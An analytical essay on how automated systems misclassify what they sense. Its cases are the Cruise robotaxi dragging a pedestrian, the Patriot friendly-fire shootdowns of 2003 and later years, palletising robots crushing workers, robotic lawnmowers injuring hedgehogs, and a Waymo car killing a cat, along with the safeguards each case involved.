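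### A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk

Cruise had good reason to make its cars pull over, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the name because it only describes a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option.

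City emergency crews had complained dozens of times that robotaxis blocked roads and disrupted their work. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to such criticism. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motive, and the published analysis gives no reason for the pullover beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

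Pulling over is only safe if the car can move without hurting the person it has just hit. After a true side impact, that person is probably next to the car. After a frontal impact, they may be underneath it, and moving is then about the worst thing the car can do. The classification "side impact" therefore served as permission to move, and when it was wrong, a safety manoeuvre became the harmful act. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, wrote that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. (The department also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pullover when they met the day after the crash.)

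The car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds, too short a time for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her. In notes from an internal review, one of them recalled seeing her on the hood and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to check these accounts.

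Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects. The threshold from the first section supports this. Blocking a lane for a few more seconds does far less harm than driving over a person, so the car should stay still even if there is only a small chance that someone is under it. Waiting has risks, since staff can be slow to answer and another driver may run into the stopped car. But the Cruise car was doing less than 20 mph on a city street, where being hit from behind would probably have been much less serious than what happened.

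### Clues the software did not connect

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's wide-angle left side camera from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under the car. This seems likely, because such images are rare and a developer would have to stage or simulate them.

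The car also detected her effect on its wheels. The anti-lock brakes activated when the left front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the car's motion. The left rear wheel's rotation then no longer matched that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", which made it stop.

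Cruise used degraded states for malfunctions in the car itself, so the software had misclassified a second event by treating the trapped woman as a vehicle fault. This error, triggered by wheel slip, may have spared her a much longer dragging, because according to Quinn Emanuel the cars were programmed to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman points out that Cruise's own definition of the state calls for slowing gradually.

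The software could also have used its recent tracking data. It had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, and three seconds later it detected a collision with something that was not a vehicle. Koopman says the car had in essence forgotten her.

At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. He had deduced this from the car's path in a recording sent to the remote assistance centre, and he noted that the video moved vertically. The car was therefore recording useful evidence while it moved. But he had hours to think and already knew that the car had hit someone, so his deduction does not show that software could have reached the same conclusion in a twentieth of a second.

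### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent and Koopman disagree most about the first impact. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. It assumes that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt from the Cruise car's speed. A driver who began to react when the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

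This comparison slightly overstates how quickly the driver had to react. A braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed, so it does not have to stop within those 2.9 seconds. Exponent allowed for this in its calculation for the Cruise car, and found that a brake request 0.78 seconds before impact would just have avoided contact. If a human-driven car's brakes take hold about as quickly, the driver had 2.9 − 0.78, or about 2.1 seconds, to react. Only the quickest of the surprised drivers would have reacted in that time, so Exponent's conclusion still holds, but narrowly.

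It does not hold for a driver who was already wary. Exponent gives 1.1 to 1.6 seconds as the reaction time for an expected hazard, which is well within 2.1 seconds. It uses these faster times only from the moment she landed in the Cruise car's lane, when nobody could have stopped in time. Yet a careful driver tends to slow down on seeing a woman standing in the next lane with a car heading for her. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have noticed the Nissan's impact and braked, and that others would have missed it because of glare or because the car's windscreen pillar blocked their view.

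Koopman's argument is about the computer, which has no windscreen pillar blocking its view and should not need two seconds to react. He writes that the car had enough time to avoid her completely if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent's figures support this only if the car responded with no delay, because she landed 0.78 seconds before impact, which was also the last moment when a brake request could have prevented the collision. The car took about half a second to respond. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman acknowledges that some delay may be unavoidable, but argues that even a slightly faster response would have reduced the harm. Exponent agrees that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

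Koopman has a better argument about the seconds before she landed. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the forecast paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. The car only had to slow down because someone was about to be hit, or had just been hit, a few feet away. Cruise employees later called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and it would be hard to forecast where a person will land after being struck, but the car did not need that forecast to slow down.

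Even if the software had reacted only when the Nissan hit the woman, it would have had the same 2.1 seconds to request braking, which is ample for a computer. Exponent nevertheless writes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure for the last useful brake request. It does list the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

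Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. Koopman thinks speeding up may still have broken California's rule for drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The rule is less strict than he suggests, because it requires drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. He makes a stronger practical point, that a car that speeds up because of a confident forecast has less time to react if something unexpected happens.

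The two sides are answering different questions, so both can be right. A surprised human driver would probably have hit her, and the car had the information and the time to avoid her. Which standard should apply depends partly on what robotaxi companies promise, and Koopman notes that the industry often advertises better sensors and faster reactions than a human's. There is no such dispute about the car's second movement. Exponent states that an alert driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

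### The recall and what it left alone

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. According to the recall report, the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection system and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2.

This is close to a perfect-perception test, but Cruise did not explain how the update worked. The new software may have corrected the perceptual error by classifying the impact correctly, or it may have applied a more cautious rule that kept the car still after a wider range of impacts. Exponent's account of the old rules is better evidence. Under those rules, a correct reading of the impact would have led to an emergency stop, so a perceptual error caused the dragging. But the same error would have been harmless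 if Cruise's engineers had not also decided that a car could move by itself after a side impact with a possible pedestrian.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. In a statement quoted in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* (Krisher, 2023), the company presented the recall as something it was doing even though such crashes were rare. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. At one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 40%. At one per 100 million, it is about 5%. A single crash can't establish the rate, but this one fits one per 10 million miles better than one per 100 million.

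The recall did not address how the car behaved before the first impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary, lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and in each the car had tried to avoid it. The agency closed the investigation because the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations. It made no finding on whether the cars should have slowed down sooner, which was Koopman's main complaint.

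In May 2025, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi from another company, Zoox, and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stationary or moving very slowly could stop detecting a person lying next to it and drive off. Zoox updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles. Its cars also have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but an alert protects the person on the ground only if the car stays stopped until they respond.

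## The Patriot shootdown of 2003: a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado jet that was returning to its base. The shootdown killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams of IX(B) Squadron. The battery's computer had labelled their aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

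Unlike the Uber and Cruise cars, a Patriot battery has a category of targets, missiles, and its software misclassified the Tornado as one. The battery's goal was as intended. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. If the software had classified the Tornado as any kind of aircraft, the battery would probably not have fired.

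The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The board and the US Army's investigators worked in parallel and exchanged information.

### How a descending jet matched a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the object an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When no reply came, they fired.

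Patriot's software labelled a track by comparing it with programmed criteria, mainly about how the object was flying. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the factors the software analysed. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began descending towards the base. The British board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", to fit the weapons Iraq was known to have.

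Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and persistent critic of Patriot, argued in The Register's *Patriot missile* that speed should have distinguished the jet from a missile. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about Mach 2, while the Tornado can't have been flying faster than about Mach 0.8. The worldwide criteria may have allowed for much slower missiles than the HARM, or given speed little weight, but they are not public, so the question remains open.

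According to The Cove, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was labelled a missile. At Mach 2, a missile covers nearly 70 miles in that time. If the three-minute figure is right, the track's slow progress was evidence against the label.

Postol also inferred that the battery's data recorder had not been running. This is consistent with the British board's list of evidence, which consists of the Tornado's own recorder, the wreckage and witness statements. Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes could read each label in a log, but no such log is public for the Tornado shootdown, and the account of what the Patriot crew saw may rest largely on their memories.

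### Friend-or-foe signals and other checks

The electronic query is part of a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a radar unit sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a code. The reply does not depend on how the aircraft is flying, which makes it a valuable check on a label. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two forms of IFF, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the mislabelling and the launch.

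That check failed, and so did every other safeguard that might have made up for it.

| Safeguard | What it offered | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 reply | proof that the track was friendly | the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power |
| Mode 1 reply | a second way to get that proof | the battery had not loaded the codes |
| Links to battalion headquarters | a picture of the surrounding air traffic | the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
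| Cockpit warning | a prompt to follow the procedure for a dead transponder | some power failures did not trigger it |
| Return routes | a path home clear of the batteries | planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions |
| Waiting | a probable change of label as the jet's path changed | the Army trained crews to fire early |

The British board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they may have made no difference. If the transponder had lost power, it could not have responded in either mode. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to anyone during the mission, although it had passed a ground check before take-off.

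The missing communication links probably mattered more. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so its crew saw little beyond what their own radar showed. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder. A crew with complete information might have noticed that the supposed missile was following a friendly aircraft home on a published route.

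An IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile. Patriot's software counted silence towards the label "missile". The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. If one friendly flight in 20 failed to answer (an invented figure), there would be 200 silent friendly flights for every enemy missile. The flight-profile criteria would have to exclude more than 199 of those 200 for a silent track that met them to be more likely a missile than a friendly aircraft, and broad criteria are poorly suited to that.

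### A minute to decide

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning without a direct link to headquarters. According to the board, the crew launched the missile themselves. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

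The Army had reached a similar conclusion in a July 2003 briefing. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training the officers who control Patriot batteries to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, led the Army's later efforts to make its crews more vigilant. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. A general had described the crews' task to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Uber's operator in Tempe had a similar task, and she looked away from the road. The Patriot crew was watching the screen, but it showed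 them little except the label, so their attention added almost nothing to the machine's classification.

The American and British authorities published their findings on the same day in May 2004. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but it also faulted the criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the training, the battery's isolation and the planning of air routes. In his statement to Parliament, the defence minister Caplin (2004) singled out the transponder, the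 wide criteria and the rules of engagement.

The British account explains more. Both armed forces knew that transponders could fail, since there was a procedure for flying without one. Yet a crew could follow the rules correctly and still treat a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder as a missile and fire on it. The board described those rules as "not robust enough".

### A perception fault or a decision?

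Nobody has reported a malfunction in the battery's radar or software that night. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. If so, the shootdown is a case of functional insufficiency, like the Cruise crash. The software measured a flight path, compared it with its criteria for a missile and found a match. The label was wrong because some aircraft fit those criteria as well as missiles did.

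Whoever sets such criteria is deciding which mistake is worse, a missed missile or a false alarm. There are good reasons to set them broadly. A crew that misses a real anti-radiation missile may die, and the troops it protects lose their defence against ballistic missiles. Broad criteria might well save lives in a heavy attack by an unfamiliar enemy when few friendly aircraft are nearby.

Conditions in Iraq were very different, with some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which brought down friendly aircraft. Although that is only about one shootdown for every 20,000 friendly flights, it is nearly one in five of the times Patriot fired.

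It seems that nobody had weighed the two mistakes against each other for this war. The criteria were generic, and parts of the system came from a setting with even fewer friendly aircraft. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army came to trust it. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but the warning had no effect.

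So people had chosen the broad criteria, but for other conditions, and then left them in place. This led to a distribution shift, because rules suited to heavy missile attacks were applied in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The battery's goal still seems to have been sound, and events that night came close to testing how it would act with perfect perception. The lead Tornado, presumably on much the same descent, had a transponder that sent the correct reply, and the battery did not fire at it. A weapon with the wrong goal, such as destroying anything that approached, would have fired at both aircraft.

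### The Navy jet lost ten days later

On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier from central Iraq. According to the CENTCOM summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, nearer the front, then made it too. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

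Agreement between observers is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that each of two radars has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false missile on a given night. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one on the same night once in 10,000 nights. If a single source of interference causes every false missile on both radars, this will happen once in 100 nights, and the second radar will add no evidence to the first.

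Hawley says electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. In his account, the interceptor's own seeker looked for the missile, found none and homed in on White's F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If he is right, only the interceptor mistook the jet for a missile, not the system on the ground. His account is more convincing than the CENTCOM summary, which does not explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. However, the Defense Science Board also wrote that the system had classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile.

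After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that commanders could take another look before anything fired. On April 2, according to Hawley, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

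After White's death, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's permission to fire without specific approval, even in self-defence. The Army later increased oversight of the firing process and began teaching crews to question the system's labels, which Hawley considers an important change. He adds that it did not lengthen their training by much.

### Later cases, and what is known about Kuwait in 2026

A similar error happened on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea and hit one. The ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni force then attacking the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists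 problems with IFF, the data link and radar, which are much the same kinds of check that failed in 2003. This time the investigators blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they found "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

In March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot the jets down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

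Kuwait owns Patriot batteries, and some commentators immediately suspected them. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026), published within days, presented a Patriot as the likely cause and drew a lesson about the dangers of AI. But by then the Wall Street Journal had reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might be responsible, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

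The evidence for the fighter has grown a little since. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, called the newspaper's claim uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots in the title said on state television that their low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis into firing. This is possible, but the claim is also useful to Iran as propaganda. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote that specialists had analysed images indicating that a missile from an F/A-18 hit at least one of the jets, but that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause.

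Nothing published so far shows that software mislabelled the F-15Es. If a Kuwaiti fighter did shoot them down, its pilot may have identified them by eye, from a radar display or on instructions from the ground, and only some of these methods involve a machine's label. It is also unclear whether software mislabelled an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) gives CENTCOM's preliminary explanation as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", which could describe a mistake by either a pilot or a computer.

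## A packing robot and robotic lawnmowers: machines with no label for a living body

On the evening of November 7, 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The robot's job was to lift boxes of peppers and stack them on pallets. The man, who was in his 40s, worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working. He died of head and chest injuries.

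Police first believed that the robot's sensor had recognised the worker as a box, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* carried a news agency's version of this account. But two days after the death, one officer told reporters that the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes, without advanced AI, and another, speaking anonymously, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which the second officer thought had probably triggered it. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* includes both officers' statements and adds that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine.

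The police were still checking for defects at that stage, and they do not appear to have published a final finding. Despite the correction, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, still has the first account. It lists the death as a failure to tell the man from the boxes, under "lack of capability or robustness".

### A detector that knows only boxes

A system can confuse two things only if it has a way of telling them apart, so the officer's denial makes sense even though the robot handled the man much as it would a box. Patriot's software had separate categories for aircraft and missiles, and put the Tornado in the wrong one. The Goseong robot's sensors seem to have detected only whether a box was there, so an empty belt, a dropped glove and a human being would all have registered as "no box".

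If the officer was right that the man was holding a box, the robot correctly detected a box. A flawless box detector would have done the same, and the robot would still have reached for the box and caught the man holding it. If the sensor reacted to his body, as the police first thought, the detection was wrong and a better box detector would have helped, but only until somebody walked up to the robot with a box, which is ordinary in a packing plant.

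The perfect-perception test does not work well on a machine like this. A correct description of the scene would be "a man is holding a box", but the robot could use only the part about the box because it had no rule about people. An engineer would first have to add a label for people and decide what the robot should do about them, which would change its instructions as well as its perception. The makers surely did not want the robot to crush anyone, but as far as the public record shows, they had not expressed that goal in any form the picking software could act on.

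An earlier death in Western Australia involved even simpler sensing. According to WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), a machine operator at a fertiliser factory accidentally activated a light sensor on a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods on pallets. The arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers where it picked up its loads. A simple light sensor registers only that something has blocked or reflected its beam. The robot could treat anything that triggered the sensor as a load because a fence was supposed to keep everything else away.

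That fence was in effect part of the classifier, and the factory had weakened it. After the robot went into service, somebody added another gate and left a gap that a person could squeeze through without setting off any safety device. The operator went in while the power was on. The sensor had not changed, but the robot's programmed interpretation of its signal was no longer reliable.

### Keeping people safe without recognising them

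Industrial robots have worked near people for decades without being able to recognise them. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes traditional robots, which cages and cells separate from workers, from newer ones that share the workers' space. Both kinds rely on responses that don't depend on what the object is, like the Cruise car's braking for occupied space.

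| Measure | What sets it off | What the robot does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with a switch on the gate | the gate opens | stops | someone who gets through a gap, or who is inside when the gate closes |
| Light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) | anything breaks a beam | stops | someone already past the beams |
| Separation monitoring | anything comes closer than a set distance | slows, then stops | someone hidden from the scanner |
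| Force limiting | contact exceeds a set force | stops or gives way | harm from a sharp tool or load |

Separation monitoring takes a little arithmetic. The robot has to come to rest before a person walking towards it can reach it, so the minimum distance is roughly

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + a margin for error

Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, its controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and it then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. The robot must therefore begin to stop when anything, whether a worker or a runaway trolley, comes within 0.89 metres, plus the margin.

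Force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, gave a limit for each region of the body, including 140 newtons for pressing on the chest (about the weight of 14 kg) and 65 newtons for the face (about the weight of 6.6 kg). It would be hard to keep a robot that moves full boxes at speed within such limits, which is one reason heavy palletisers generally stand behind fences.

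The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has included the requirements of that specification since its revision in February 2025. The new edition took nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and also spells out functional safety requirements that the old one left implicit. Functional safety concerns whether the sensors and controls meant to prevent harm will work when needed. The second part of the standard covers the whole robot cell during commissioning and maintenance as well as normal operation (ISO, 2025).

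Maintenance matters because it brings people inside the safety fence. The man in Goseong was checking the robot. Asia Business Daily reports 355 casualties from industrial robots in South Korea between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. In just over half of the cases, the machine caught or trapped the person. The newspaper also describes the later death of a woman who was cleaning robot equipment when a colleague accidentally started it.

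Another palletising robot killed a man in Goseong county in September 2026, at a factory belonging to an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. Two workers had gone into the robot's area to look into a fault. One came out, thought the other had left too, and pressed the reset button, according to the company disclosure reported in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). Here the colleague made the category error, by taking an occupied cell for an empty one.

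The standard precaution against this mistake is for each worker to fix a personal padlock and tag to the power switch before going in, so that the machine cannot restart until everyone has come out and removed their own lock. 최 (2026) reported in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* that labour ministry investigators found nobody had taken the lock-and-tag steps, and that the dead man's usual job was driving a forklift. A padlock would probably have saved him, even though it cannot detect a person.

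Safeguards that stop a robot for any object, whatever it is, have a weak point where goods enter and leave. A light curtain that stopped the robot for every box would make the robot useless, so engineers often suspend the curtain briefly while a load passes through. The system then has to tell a load from a person, usually by crude signs such as the order in which the object blocks several beams. A more capable detector would help, but it would have to be reliable enough to replace a barrier that works without classifying objects.

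### Hedgehogs under the mower

Unlike a factory robot's cell, which can be closed to people, a garden is open to animals. Robotic lawnmowers work there unattended, often at night, when hedgehogs are looking for food. Traditional models stay inside a boundary wire and detect obstacles by bumping into them. By default, they treat anything inside the wire that does not push back hard enough as grass, including small animals.

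Hedgehogs are badly suited to this arrangement because they curl up when threatened instead of running. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models of mower into dead hedgehogs. They used carcasses in four weight classes, placed each in three positions, and sorted the damage into six categories. All the models had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected the dependent young, which weigh less than 200 grams. Some models did extensive damage, while others consistently did none.

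The most useful result is that the models differed, which suggests that a mower can be safe for hedgehogs without being able to recognise them. In the 2021 tests, mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive did better. A later study by Rasmussen and other colleagues, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs and Designing a Safety Test* (2024), tested 19 models and did not find that the technical features it examined changed the risk of injury. The animal's size did affect the risk, especially its height. With one exception, the mowers again detected the carcasses only by touching them.

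The disagreement over design features is a good argument for testing each finished machine, since a buyer cannot safely infer from the blades or wheels what a model will do to a hedgehog. The 2024 study sets out a standard safety test that measures what a particular model does to a hedgehog in a collision. Such tests use carcasses, which cannot run away or change posture, so they measure the harm a mower does once it reaches an animal but not how often it reaches one.

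Nobody knows how often that happens. Munich's environment department, the Referat für Klima- und Umweltschutz, notes in *Umsetzung eines nächtlichen Fahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz von Igeln* (2025) that injured hedgehogs may die in hiding and that owners are unlikely to report injuries caused by their own mowers. Investigators could read records from the Uber and Cruise cars, but a mower's owner may find only an injured animal, and often nothing at all.

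Consumer organisations have tested mowers for years, but mainly for risks to people. Consumer NZ's most important safety test checks whether a mower stops moving and cutting when testers put a fake foot in its path. Which?'s *How we test robot lawn mowers* describes a similar test with a foot probe in a training shoe. A mower can pass either test and still run over a hedgehog, which is lower and softer than a shoe.

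Robotic lawnmowers can also injure human feet. The Munich paper cites the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest, which found that mowers run over anything too small for them to detect. The mowers did not stop when testers pushed a beech rod several centimetres thick underneath, and some reacted late or not at all to a dummy of a crawling child's foot.

### Cameras and night-time bans

Many newer mowers can detect objects before touching them. According to Consumer Reports, they use AI vision, lidar and other sensors to decide what to cut and what to avoid. This could make them much safer for hedgehogs, but there is little public evidence so far. A reviewer for Galaxus, an online retailer that sells mowers, informally tested one camera-equipped model, the Yuka Mini, with a dummy hedgehog and reported that it recognised the dummy and drove round it every time. The reviewer still advised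 running robotic mowers only during the day.

Some camera mowers are supposed to cut only what is green. A mower that follows this rule needs no label for hedgehogs to avoid them, because they are brown. The rule would protect a green frog less well, and cameras detect colour poorly in the dark. Galaxus, summarising a Stiftung Warentest comparison, also reports that two such mowers had problems wherever the border around the lawn was too narrow.

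Several German cities protect hedgehogs by banning robotic mowers at night. Cologne was the first large city to do so, in October 2024. Mainz followed in April 2025 with a ban that runs from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise (City of Mainz, *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force*, 2026). A decree by the City of Chemnitz sets the same hours and defines a robotic mower as any robot that mows a given area automatically, without remote control, so it covers mowers with excellent cameras as well as those with only a bumper. In Switzerland, politicians have proposed similar bans in Bern and Biel, according to the animal-rights party Tier im Fokus (2026).

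Like a factory fence, a night ban works regardless of what the machine can recognise. But it doesn't protect a hedgehog that is out in daylight, just as a fence doesn't protect someone on the robot's side of it. A ban is also hard to enforce in private gardens. In May 2025, Munich's environment department advised against one, citing this difficulty, doubts about whether the city had the legal power, and a lack of local figures on the danger. It pointed out that a local noise rule already forbids private use of the mowers between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., and proposed that the mayor press for a national ban instead.

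Germany has not yet passed a national rule on mowing at night. The government's 2024 draft of a new animal protection law would have banned mowing non-commercial lawns after dusk unless the user took suitable steps to protect vertebrates, for example by using a mower designed to spare hedgehogs. That exception would have rewarded better machines, which a simple curfew doesn't do. According to a paper by the City of Karlsruhe, the draft failed in November 2024 and the next government has not taken it up, but the German Association of Cities backed an explicit night ban in federal conservation law in January 2026.

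### The cat under the robotaxi

A Waymo robotaxi killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco on October 27, 2025, while picking up passengers. Waymo said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Security video later showed that the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds (Mission Local, 2025). A woman had crouched by the front of the car to coax the cat out, and the car drove off once she had moved out of its path.

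The car could not detect the cat once the animal was underneath it. A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed to The New York Times that the company's cars have no sensors there (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025). Witnesses told Mission Local that the cat sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under, so the car may have detected it earlier. The public accounts do not establish whether it did, or what label the software gave the cat.

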